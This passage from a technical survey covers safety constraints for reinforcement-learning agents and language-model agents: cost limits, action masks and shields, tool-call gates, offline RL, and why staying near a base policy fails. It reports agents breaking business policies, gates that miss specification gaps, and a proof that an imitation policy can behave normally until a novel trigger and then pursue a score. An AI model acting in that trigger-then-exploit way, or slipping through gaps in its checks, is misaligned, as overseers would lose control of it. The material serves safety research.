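where ε<sub>*C*</sub> is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess is about 1,400 × ε<sub>*C*</sub>. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound says nothing once ε<sub>*C*</sub> reaches about 0.07.

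The guarantee also assumes that the cost estimates are exact and that some policy within the trust region satisfies the limit. The practical algorithm uses samples and approximations, so it can exceed the limit. When that happens, it takes a recovery step that aims only to reduce cost. As a further safety margin, Achiam and colleagues usually added a learned prediction of whether the agent was about to enter an unsafe state.

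The method was tested on simulated agents that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. It kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, while a method that adjusted a penalty gradually often exceeded the limit. Fixed penalties were hard to set. For a four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and a weight of 5 stopped the robot from learning to earn any reward.

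Unlike the trust region, the cost limit doesn't move with the policy, so the allowed harm doesn't build up from one update to the next. But someone has to define the harm in advance, whereas a plausibility cutoff can exclude an exploit that nobody has thought of. The limit also applies only to the average cost per run. If a disaster is assigned a cost of 1,000 and the limit is 1, the agent can cause a disaster in one of every thousand runs and still meet the limit. Ruling out particular actions requires a different mechanism, such as a shield.

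## Removing actions from the choice: masks and shields

The simplest way to rule out an action is to remove it from the agent's options, which is called *action masking*. The agent's network computes a logit for every action, and the program replaces the logits of disallowed actions with minus infinity or a very large negative number. Softmax then gives those actions practically zero probability, and the other actions keep their relative probabilities.

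Masks and shields resemble a token cutoff, but they usually define the allowed actions by a rule rather than a probability. A chess program masks an illegal move no matter how much probability its network assigns to it. The protection therefore depends on the rule being right, not on the accuracy of the proxy score, value estimates or base distribution.

### Why learning still works

A *policy gradient* algorithm, such as PPO, updates the network along a gradient that makes rewarded actions more likely. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show how a mask changes this gradient. Suppose four actions have equal logits, and the agent takes the first one and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is 0.75 for the first logit and −0.25 for each of the others. If a mask disallows the third action, the gradient becomes 0.67 for the first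 logit, −0.33 for the second and fourth, and zero for the third.

Masking still gives a valid policy gradient. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable, so the usual theorem applies to the masked policy. The update must also use the masked probabilities. When Huang and Ontañón sampled with the mask but computed updates without it, the policy changed much more sharply between updates.

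In a small strategy game where workers gather resources, agents trained with a mask reached the target score of 40 on all four map sizes. On the largest map, a random choice of unit to command is valid only 0.35% of the time. Agents trained without a mask, but with a penalty for each invalid action, reached 40 only on the smallest map and with only one of the four penalty sizes tried. They never averaged more than 1 on the larger maps.

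The mask has to stay on after training. Without it, the trained agents' average score fell to 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest, where they selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game. A masked action's logit gets no gradient, so training does little to make the network avoid that action.

### Looking further than one step

Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. The agent driving it chooses an action once a second, and a mask forbids only actions that would cause a collision within that second. At 12 m from the wall, the mask lets the car keep its speed, because it will still be 2 m away a second later. But at that point no action is safe, because even with full braking the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

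A safe mask has to check that the car can still stop *after* the action. If the car keeps its speed for a second, it moves 10 m closer to the wall and then needs another 10 m to stop, so the mask must forbid keeping speed whenever the wall is less than 20 m away.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give a general method for building such a mask, which they call a *shield*:

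1. Write a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.
2. Build a simplified model of the environment, with finitely many states, that allows everything the real environment might do.
3. Combine them into a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses how to act. The agent loses if it ever violates the specification.
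4. Find all the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. To do this, start with the states that satisfy the specification, and repeatedly remove any from which the environment can force the agent out of the set.
5. At each step, permit only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

One example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve can add up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close.

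Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification, during training or afterwards, and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, it could lead to a violation that the agent can't reliably prevent. Unlike the bounds for KL divergence or a ratio cap, the safety guarantee doesn't depend on how likely the harm was under a base policy.

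A shield guarantees safety only if the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe, the shield observes the relevant facts correctly, and the model includes everything the real environment can do. If a wet road reduces the car's braking to 3 m/s², the car needs almost 17 m to stop, and a shield designed for 5 m/s² will let it crash.

Exact shields also take a lot of computation. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that the amount grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small problems. Designers of larger systems often use approximations that block some safe actions but never permit an unsafe one.

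### Masking, replacement and projection

A safety check can also act after the agent has chosen. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, picked at random or supplied by a backup controller. *Projection* swaps it for the closest safe action. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues implement masking by shrinking the whole range to fit the safe part. For example, a steering range of −30° to 30° would shrink to −10° to 10° if only those angles were currently safe.

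| Method | Agent outputs 24° | Agent outputs 6° |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | a random safe angle, or the backup controller's choice | 6° |
| Projection | 10° | 6° |
| Masking by rescaling | 8° | 2° |

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. None of the three violated the safety specification, while ordinary agents still violated it after their training had converged. Replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. These are simple tasks with accurate models, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

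Projection can turn different actions into the same safe action, a problem *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls *action aliasing*. For example, outputs of 11° and 30° both become 10° and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn that 11° was nearly right. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores this information. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, adding a penalty for each intervention gave the best results for both projection and replacement.

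Their version of continuous masking requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range. If the full range were centred on 0° and the safe angles ran from −10° to 30°, the method could use only the angles from −10° to 10°. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking to more flexible shapes and demonstrates it on four benchmarks.

### Learned masks

When nobody can write down the rules, a designer can train a model to supply the mask. Huang and Ontañón mention an early example from 2018, in which Zahavy and colleagues trained an *action elimination network* to reduce the set of actions in text-based games. A language model can do something similar by proposing a short list of candidate actions, which excludes all others.

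The guarantee is then only statistical. Suppose a learned mask has an independent 0.1% chance of letting a harmful action through at each step, and the agent always takes that action because it scores well. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 63%. Real errors are often worse than independent ones, because a network that misjudges a situation once will probably misjudge it again, and an agent rewarded for the harmful action learns to return to that situation.

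*SOCpilot* (2026) uses fixed rules to check the plans that a language model proposes for responding to cybersecurity incidents. The rules made the plans more precise in every condition without reducing how much of the task the plans covered. But all the violations were of two rules about approval. The other rules never applied, so the experiment didn't test them.

### Grammars guarantee form and change the odds

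Programs often need a language model's output in an exact format, such as valid computer code. A *grammar* defines which strings are valid. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the usual way to enforce a grammar, in which a checker masks, at each step, every token that would leave no valid completion. Like a shield, the checker takes later steps into account.

The mask can badly distort the model's distribution. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model gives equal probability to all 32 binary strings of length five. The grammar allows every string that starts with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. That leaves 17 valid strings, each of which should have probability 1/17. But the model generates 0 as the first digit half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 gets probability 1/2 and each other valid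 string gets 1/32. Top-p sampling distorts the probabilities of whole texts in a similar way, because it also rescales at every step.

A program can avoid this by generating whole strings without a mask and discarding the invalid ones. This takes about two attempts per valid string here, but about a million if only one string in a million is valid. To avoid it in one pass, the program would have to weight each token by the total probability of its valid completions, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues on *grammar-aligned decoding*, which approaches the correct distribution in the long run.

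Even a perfect correction would guarantee only the form of the output. A valid database command can still delete every record.

### Limits on agents' tool calls

Language models increasingly act through *tools*, such as programs that cancel bookings or send payments. A gate can check each tool call and block it before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (2025) writes each rule as a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might require the user to confirm a large payment. Some rules depend on where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks which earlier messages and files may have influenced each action. The system can block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, and allow one that depends only on public information.

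Three recent projects measured what such gates do to task completion. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates by hand for a simulated airline's customer service. The tools there carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Without gates, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without an error message. One gate was right all 161 times it fired and supplied almost all the benefit, while another was right only 5% of the time.

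*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn written policies into rules, then checks the rules automatically. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a plan that a program verifies before the agent acts. When the gate blocks a call, the plan gives the agent another way to proceed.

| System | Agent and task | Violations, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
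|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, airline | not reported | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of changes | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of changes | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 18.0% → 0% of tasks | 64.0% → 88.0% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 12.3% → 0% of tasks | 53.5% → 90.4% |
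| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, long office and file tasks | 44.2% → 0% of tasks | 30.2% → 18.6% |

Blocking forbidden changes can raise the completion rate, because such changes often ruin the task too. Neither difference in completion rate that Yu and colleagues report is statistically significant. With the gate, however, their airline agent was more likely to succeed on two, three or four attempts in a row, and it made only a third as many changes.

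He et al. counted violations of the same specifications that their gate enforces, so the zero counts follow from the design. On the long tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks overall with the system than without it, but the share it completed without breaking a rule rose from 11.6%.

Plans also help enforce requirements that a gate alone can't. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, blocking the write doesn't help, and the agent may not make a later call that the gate could block. The verifier in He et al. therefore checks that every route to completion in the plan includes the required step.

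### Gaps in the specification

The main objection to masks and shields is that they are only as good as their specifications. *NOMOS* reports some rules that were too loose and others that were too strict. Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail test, 21 fell under two policy clauses that the compiled rules had left out. The separate rules used to measure violations had also missed some of these cases, and correcting those rules raised the measured violation rate from 3.3% to 6.9%. In a banking test, the gate stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 trials the agent redirected the payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

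One overly strict rule required users to authenticate before any action, which blocked the tools that perform authentication. Another forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when a company needs to send them.

Formal proof doesn't remove this problem. *VeriGuard* (2025) proves that policy code satisfies its formal conditions, but those conditions may not match what people meant. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy matches the user's intentions.

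Defenders of the approach can reply that a written rule is much easier for people to inspect and correct than a neural network. Yu and colleagues' automatic checks caught structural defects in 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. Yu and colleagues found the faulty payment rule by replaying recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. For physical systems, Krasowski and colleagues describe *model monitors*, which compare the safety model's predictions with what happens and can reveal that the model is wrong.

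Designers can also make some gaps fail safely. For example, a rule that allows a payment only when an approval is on record will block the payment if the record is missing, whereas a rule that forbids only payments flagged as fraudulent will let a fraudulent payment through if detection fails.

These remedies work well for harms that someone can describe. To guard against unforeseen harms, such as the exploit in the running example, a designer can also apply a plausibility cutoff or a quantilizer to the options that a mask leaves. But the mask scales up the probabilities of those options. If it removes 90% of the base probability, each remaining option becomes ten times as likely, and a 0.1-quantilizer can then increase its probability up to tenfold again. An unlisted exploit could therefore become up to 100 times as likely as it was under the original base, compared with at most ten times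 using the quantilizer alone.

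## Offline reinforcement learning: staying within the data

Someone has to write down which actions a mask allows, whereas *offline reinforcement learning* can infer them from a record of past behaviour. The agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records, and can't try anything new while it learns. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the data, in this case the doctors' usual practice. It is the base distribution because it determines which actions the data provide evidence about.

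### How extrapolation error arises

Most offline methods estimate a *value* for each action in each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. *Q-learning* repeatedly updates these values from recorded steps:

value(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γ × max value(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the recorded reward, *s*′ is the state that followed, and γ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every action available in *s*′, including those nobody has tried there.

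Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients in the same condition. Doctors gave 900 of them 10 mg of a drug, with an average benefit of 1, and gave the other 100 20 mg, with an average benefit of 2. Nobody received 30 mg, which would actually have an average benefit of −5. A model that fits a straight line to these records predicts a benefit of 3 for 30 mg, so an algorithm that picks the dose with the highest predicted benefit would pick 30 mg.

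Later updates spread the error to earlier decisions. Suppose doctors can treat a patient immediately with another method, for a reliable reward of 2.2, or wait a day and then choose a dose. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if the doctor then gives 20 mg. But the update uses the false value of 3 for 30 mg, so waiting looks worth 2.7. The agent therefore waits, gives 30 mg and gets −4.5 instead of 2.2. This can happen even if the records contain thousands of examples of both waiting and treating immediately, because the error comes from a dose nobody tried.

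Repetition makes the error larger. If the same choice of dose came up every day, the model's estimate for 30 mg would be 30, while giving 20 mg every day is really worth 20. An overestimate of 1 in the daily benefit becomes an overestimate of 10 in the total.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) calls this *extrapolation error*. It can occur even when the model isn't biased upwards. If the estimates for 100 untried actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the most overrated action will be about 2.5 too high on average, and an agent that picks the highest estimate will tend to choose that action. An agent that could still experiment would try the action, see the poor result and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't.

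In one experiment, two agents used the same learning algorithm and the same data to control the simulated one-legged robot Hopper. Only one of them chose the actions that produced the data, and the other did much worse in every trial. Another agent learned from an expert's data but soon preferred actions the expert hadn't taken, and its value estimates grew out of control. A varied dataset of a million steps didn't solve the problem either.

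### BCQ and its threshold

That paper's remedy is to take the maximum only over actions the dataset contains for the next state. In the dose example, the update then uses 2 instead of 3, and the agent correctly treats the patient immediately. If the environment is deterministic and the data include what happened after every recorded state, the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data.

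When actions vary continuously, an exact action almost never recurs. The practical algorithm, *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), therefore trains a model to imitate the recorded actions. It draws several candidates from the model, adjusts each one slightly and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. Apart from the adjustment, this is best-of-N with a learned value as the score. BCQ was the only algorithm tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every experiment.

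Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced a simpler version for problems with a fixed list of actions. If *G*(*a*) is the imitation model's probability for an action in the current state, the agent may consider only actions for which

*G*(*a*) / max *G* > τ.

The agent picks the allowed action with the highest value, and the learning update uses the same restriction. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives imitation. Contrastive decoding and min-p use essentially the same rule for tokens. However, a low probability in text generation suggests that a token may be nonsense, while in offline reinforcement learning it shows that the data contain little evidence about an action.

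In the dose example, doctors chose 20 mg one-ninth as often as 10 mg. A threshold of 0.1 keeps both doses, but a threshold of 0.3 removes 20 mg, the better dose.

The benchmark used τ = 0.3 on nine Atari games, with 10 million steps of data per game from a partly trained agent. BCQ beat every other offline method on all nine games, but on most of them it only matched the original agent without its random moves. The threshold may explain why. In most episodes, the original agent moved at random 20% of the time. In a game with four actions, its preferred action then had a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, a ratio of about 0.06. This is below 0.3, so an accurate imitation model would allow only the preferred action.

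### Four kinds of constraint

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the existing restrictions into three kinds and adds a fourth. The table applies them to the dose example.

| Constraint | What it requires | Doses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Density | The new policy's probabilities stay close to the behaviour policy's | With a KL limit of 1 nat, 20 mg at most 69% of the time |
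| Support | Each action has a behaviour probability above a threshold | 10 mg and 20 mg, in any proportion |
| Sample | The dataset contains the action for that state | 10 mg and 20 mg, in any proportion |
| Neighbourhood | Each action lies within a set distance of a recorded one | With a radius of 2 mg, 8–12 mg and 18–22 mg |

Support and sample constraints give the same result here because the dataset is large. In a smaller dataset, a dose that doctors sometimes give might not appear at all, and then only a support constraint could allow it.

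Density constraints work badly when the behaviour policy is poor. Suppose a task needs ten correct moves in a row, and the behaviour policy makes each one 5% of the time. A KL limit of 1 nat per move allows the learner to make each correct move about 56% of the time, so it completes the task in only 0.3% of attempts. A support constraint with a threshold of 1% would let it succeed every time.

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in a small grid. The behaviour policy became less likely to make the correct move as it approached the goal, and an agent with a KL-like penalty became less reliable in the same way. Another method, SPOT, is meant to impose a support constraint but penalizes rarer actions more. It did well at first, then failed where the correct move was rare. Gao and colleagues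 instead apply one fixed penalty to all actions outside the support and none to those inside.

A support constraint needs an accurate model of the behaviour policy, which is hard to learn when a dataset mixes several kinds of behaviour. A sample constraint avoids this problem but rules out any action better than the recorded ones. Mao and colleagues' method, ANQ, searches a small neighbourhood around each recorded action. The neighbourhood is smaller around actions that did better than average and larger around those that did worse, where there is more to gain from looking elsewhere.

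These methods were compared on a standard set of simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores roughly 100. The table gives the range of average scores for the methods in each category.

| Constraint | Methods | 15 walking and running tasks | 6 maze tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | AWAC, CQL, TD3+BC | 65–68 | 20–36 |
| Support | BCQ, BEAR, SPOT | 39–76 | 24–60 |
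| Sample | OneStep RL, IQL | 69 | 19–65 |
| Neighbourhood | ANQ | 80 | 74 |

ANQ did best overall, and its lead tended to grow when the data contained fewer expert examples. But the type of constraint explains only part of performance. On the walking and running tasks, the best and worst support methods were 37 points apart, while the best methods from each constraint type were within 12 points of one another.

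As the neighbourhood radius grew, ANQ's performance first rose and then fell, and its value estimates sometimes diverged. The supporting theory limits how much the network's value estimate can change between nearby actions, but not how much the true value can change. For example, if a 20 mg dose is safe and a 22 mg dose is toxic, a 2 mg radius around the safe dose includes the toxic one.

### Lowering values instead of restricting actions

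*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets the agent consider every action but lowers the values of those the data don't support. Writing *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the estimated value, it minimizes the average over the dataset of

½ × (usual squared error) + α × [ ln Σ<sub>*a*</sub> e<sup>*Q*(*s*, *a*)</sup> − *Q*(*s*, recorded action) ].

The sum covers all actions. Its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some action's estimated value is much higher than those of the recorded actions. Training reduces the penalty by lowering high values and raising the values of recorded actions.

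In the dose example, no data support the value of 30 mg, so the penalty keeps pushing it down. The values of the other doses settle where the penalty balances the squared error. If *p*(*a*) is the behaviour probability and *b*(*a*) is the probability that softmax gives the action when it uses the values as logits, each value ends up below the action's average reward by

α × ( *b*(*a*)/*p*(*a*) − 1 ).

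The method therefore lowers an action's value most when that value makes the action look much more attractive than its frequency in the data suggests. With α = 0.1, the values settle at about 1.06 for 10 mg and 1.49 for 20 mg, and the agent correctly prefers 20 mg. With α = 1, they settle at about 1.20 and 0.23, and the agent prefers 10 mg, the common but worse dose. Mao and colleagues class conservative Q-learning as a density constraint because the penalty depends on how often an action appears in the data, even though the method never limits the policy directly.

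### Keeping the old policy where data are few

*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed in 2019, changes the old policy only where there is enough evidence. It counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold *N*, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

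Suppose doctors give 10 mg to 70% of patients, 20 mg to 25% and 30 mg to 5%. Of 1,000 records, only 50 are for 30 mg, which is below the threshold of *N* = 100. SPIBB therefore keeps that dose at 5% and moves the other 95% to whichever of 10 mg and 20 mg looks better. BCQ would forbid such a poorly understood action, while a quantilizer could make it more likely.

For a problem with finitely many states and actions, SPIBB guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

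new value ≥ old value + estimated improvement − [4*V*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ)] × √( (2/*N*) × ln( 2*SA* × 2<sup>*S*</sup>/δ ) ).

*S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *V*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible value. The estimated improvement comes from a model of the environment fitted to the data. The last term allows for statistical error and shrinks as *N* grows.

The allowance is very cautious. With 10 states, 3 actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, *N* has to be about 4.5 million before the allowance falls to a tenth of *V*<sub>max</sub>. Counting is also difficult when a state is an image that may never recur exactly. The Atari benchmark left SPIBB out partly because the original paper hadn't fully specified a version for neural networks.

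### What pessimism guarantees

Restricting the agent to recorded actions doesn't help when the record of an action is misleading. If a doctor once gave 25 mg and the patient happened to recover unusually well, that dose is in the data and its estimated value is very high. Pessimism handles this by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from the estimate. It also helps when choosing among sampled answers.

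Suppose each estimate is within a margin *m*(*a*) of the true value, and the agent picks the action *â* with the highest lower bound, which is the estimate minus the margin. For any other action *g*,

true value of *â* ≥ lower bound of *â* ≥ lower bound of *g* ≥ true value of *g* − 2*m*(*g*).

The second inequality holds because the agent chose *â*, and the others hold because the margins are correct. The agent therefore does almost as well as it would by taking any action whose margin is small, however uncertain the remaining actions are.

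If the margin is 3 divided by the square root of the number of records, the dose example gives:

| Dose | Records | Average benefit | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 900 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 mg | 100 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 25 mg | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The agent chooses 20 mg. A rule that allowed any recorded dose and took the highest estimate would choose 25 mg.

Jin, Yang and Wang extended this argument to sequences of decisions in 2021. They proved that a pessimistic learner falls short of a good policy by at most twice the total margin along the good policy's own path. That year, Rashidinejad and colleagues expressed the result in terms of coverage. Let *C* be the largest ratio between how often the good policy visits any state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. With *n* recorded steps and *S* states, the shortfall is at most about √(*SC*/*n*), multiplied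 by a factor that grows with the length of the task.

The learner can therefore compete with a good policy if the data cover that policy well, even if they don't cover bad ones, a condition called *single-policy coverage*. The bound halves with four times as much data and doubles if the good policy is four times rarer in the data. If the good policy depends on an action that never appears in the data, *C* is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

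These results also assume that the records show what the actions cause. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that in observational data, choices often correlate with unrecorded facts that affect the outcome. If doctors gave 20 mg mainly to patients with milder illness, part of the dose's apparent benefit comes from the milder illness. More records would shrink the margin but not remove this error.

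### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on a wrong reward often doesn't lead to bad behaviour. The pessimism bounds would suggest otherwise, because they measure success by the recorded reward. The researchers took standard datasets and replaced the true reward with zero everywhere, with random numbers, or with its negative, which favours the opposite of what the designers wanted. They trained about 16,000 agents in total with five algorithms.

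The table shows average scores for one strongly pessimistic algorithm, ATAC. *Imitation* means copying the recorded actions without using any reward. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and the "replay" data from several policies of varying quality.

| Robot and data | Data average | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
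| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Two-legged walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium Hopper data, agents trained on any of the wrong rewards beat the agent trained on the true one. Even when the reward penalized moving forward, the robot kept hopping forward.

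Li and colleagues explain this with two facts. First, pessimism gives low values to situations outside the data, so the agent avoids actions that eventually lead there. They call this a *survival instinct*, and it accounts for later consequences that a rule checking only whether the next action is familiar would miss. Second, the data are biased in a helpful way. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so the long recordings are mostly ones in which it moved well. To stay within the data for a long time, the agent has to stay upright, and in these recordings that mostly means hopping forward.

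They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data does nearly as well as the best policy if either the reward is correct or the data have this kind of helpful bias. In both cases, the data must cover the best policy.

Li and colleagues gave the agents some help. When training on wrong rewards, they removed the recorded moments when Hopper and the walker fell, because falling would otherwise have been familiar. They also tuned the strength of pessimism using the true reward, which a developer with only a wrong reward couldn't do. In effect, the information about good behaviour came from the people who decided when episodes should end and which records to keep.

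The effect disappears when the data lack that bias. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, so staying within the data doesn't require running well. In the last row of the table, wrong rewards gave much lower scores than imitation. The replay data caused a milder version of the problem because they contain many different ways to keep going. More varied data can therefore make an agent more sensitive to a wrong reward. The effect also depends on the algorithm. On the medium walker data, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward.

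*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) later reported similar robustness in a method that learns from diabetes patients' preferences. When the researchers reversed some of the reward labels, performance fell substantially only once all the labels were wrong. If the errors simply averaged out, performance should have suffered once more than half the labels were reversed, so something else probably helped. The paper suggests that pessimism kept the policy close to the original treatment, but it didn't test this explanation separately.

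### Harm that is already in the data

Offline methods can prevent an agent from choosing the untried 30 mg dose, but they offer much less protection against harmful behaviour that is common in the data and scores well. Suppose a hospital rewards early discharge but doesn't count patients who have to return, and a third of its doctors send patients home too soon. Early discharge is then well inside the support, and its margin is small because so many records include it. A pessimistic learner could end up discharging every patient early, even though only a third of the doctors do.

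Li and colleagues warn that the survival instinct can also preserve social biases in the data, and that changing the reward labels may not easily correct them. They recommend choosing the data more carefully. In a test on 16 simulated safety tasks, they deleted every recorded step with a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC met the cost limit on about half the tasks, as did the best specialized safety method for each task. On the hardest tasks, its cost was almost six times the limit. This filtering also requires someone to have recognized and labelled the harm, which the hospital in the example had not done.

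## When the base distribution cannot be trusted

Harmful actions that are common in the base distribution, like the early discharges in the hospital example, are a problem for every method that stays near that distribution, not just for offline learning. These methods limit how far an optimizer can move from the base, so they protect against a harmful action only if it has very low probability under the base.

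### Harm that is common in the base

Suppose harmful actions have a total base probability of *p* and score higher than everything else. A quantilizer fills its top fraction *q* with them first. If *q* is larger than *p*, it takes a harmful action with probability *p*/*q*. If *q* is equal to *p* or smaller, it takes nothing else. Other methods fail in much the same way:

| Harmful share of the base | Harm from a 0.1-quantilizer | Harm from best-of-10 | KL needed to make harm certain |
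|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 100% | 98% | 1.1 nats |
| 2% | 20% | 18% | 3.9 nats |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.2 nats |

In the top row, the quantilizer still guarantees that no action becomes more than ten times as likely. But ten times a third is more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. A plausibility cutoff doesn't help either, because it keeps whatever is common.

Safety depends on the score as much as on the base. If safe actions with a total base probability of at least *q* score higher than the harmful ones, the quantilizer never takes a harmful action. A hospital that subtracted points when patients had to return might keep its quantilizer from discharging people too early, even though a third of its doctors do so.

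Models trained on web text learn from a good deal of harmful material. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token training mix and found that harmful documents made up 5.5% of the tokens. The share of a model's actions that would be harmful could differ, since this figure describes only the training text. But 5.5% is far above the one-in-a-million level at which a ratio cap gives strong protection.

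### Close to the copy but far from the person

The base distribution is usually a learned copy of a trusted person, and the copy may do harmful things that the person never does. Suppose a careful operator never opens a certain valve, but the copy opens it 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the operator to the copy is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Training minimizes the divergence in this direction, so it hardly penalizes the error.

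Suppose an agent follows the copy exactly. Its KL divergence from the copy is zero, but its divergence from the operator is infinite, because it sometimes does something the operator never does. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that two small KL divergences don't imply that the third is small. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the *triangle inequality*, which says that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

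An optimizer makes this worse because it selects for the copy's errors that score well. If opening the valve scores highly, the agent can do it every time with a KL divergence from the copy of ln(100), or 4.6 nats.

### Why unfamiliar situations are cheap to exploit

More data would correct the copy's error about the valve if the operator often had the chance to open it and never did. But the main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper concerns situations that have never come up. It assumes an idealized learner that uses *Solomonoff induction*, which predicts the person's actions by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could be producing those actions. A program of *L* bits starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so shorter programs count for more, and programs that predict the person's past actions well gain weight.

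Let *E* be an event that has never happened before. The theorem says that once *E* happens, for any target below the best achievable expected score, some policy beats the target while staying close to the copy. Its KL divergence from the copy, over the whole rest of the agent's life, is limited by the length of a short piece of code. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that might describe the person.
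2. Write a second program that behaves identically until *E* happens and then pursues the score.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code has to describe *E*, the score and the target, and it needs a fixed amount for carrying out the search.
4. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the first program.
5. *E* has never happened, so both programs have made the same predictions so far, and no past data can favour one over the other.
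6. The same is true of every program, so at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the learner's total weight is on the prediction that the person will start pursuing the score after *E*.

The copy therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the probability that the score-pursuing policy gives it. The divergence is at most Δ × ln 2 nats, and it doesn't grow with time, because the switch adds to it only once. A ratio cap of 2<sup>Δ</sup> would allow the same policy, so the problem isn't specific to KL divergence. If Δ were 20 bits, the divergence would be at most 13.9 nats, about the same as from making the exploit in the running example certain.

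The event only has to be new and easy to describe, and it can be harmless and irrelevant to the task. The agent can imitate the person until the event occurs.

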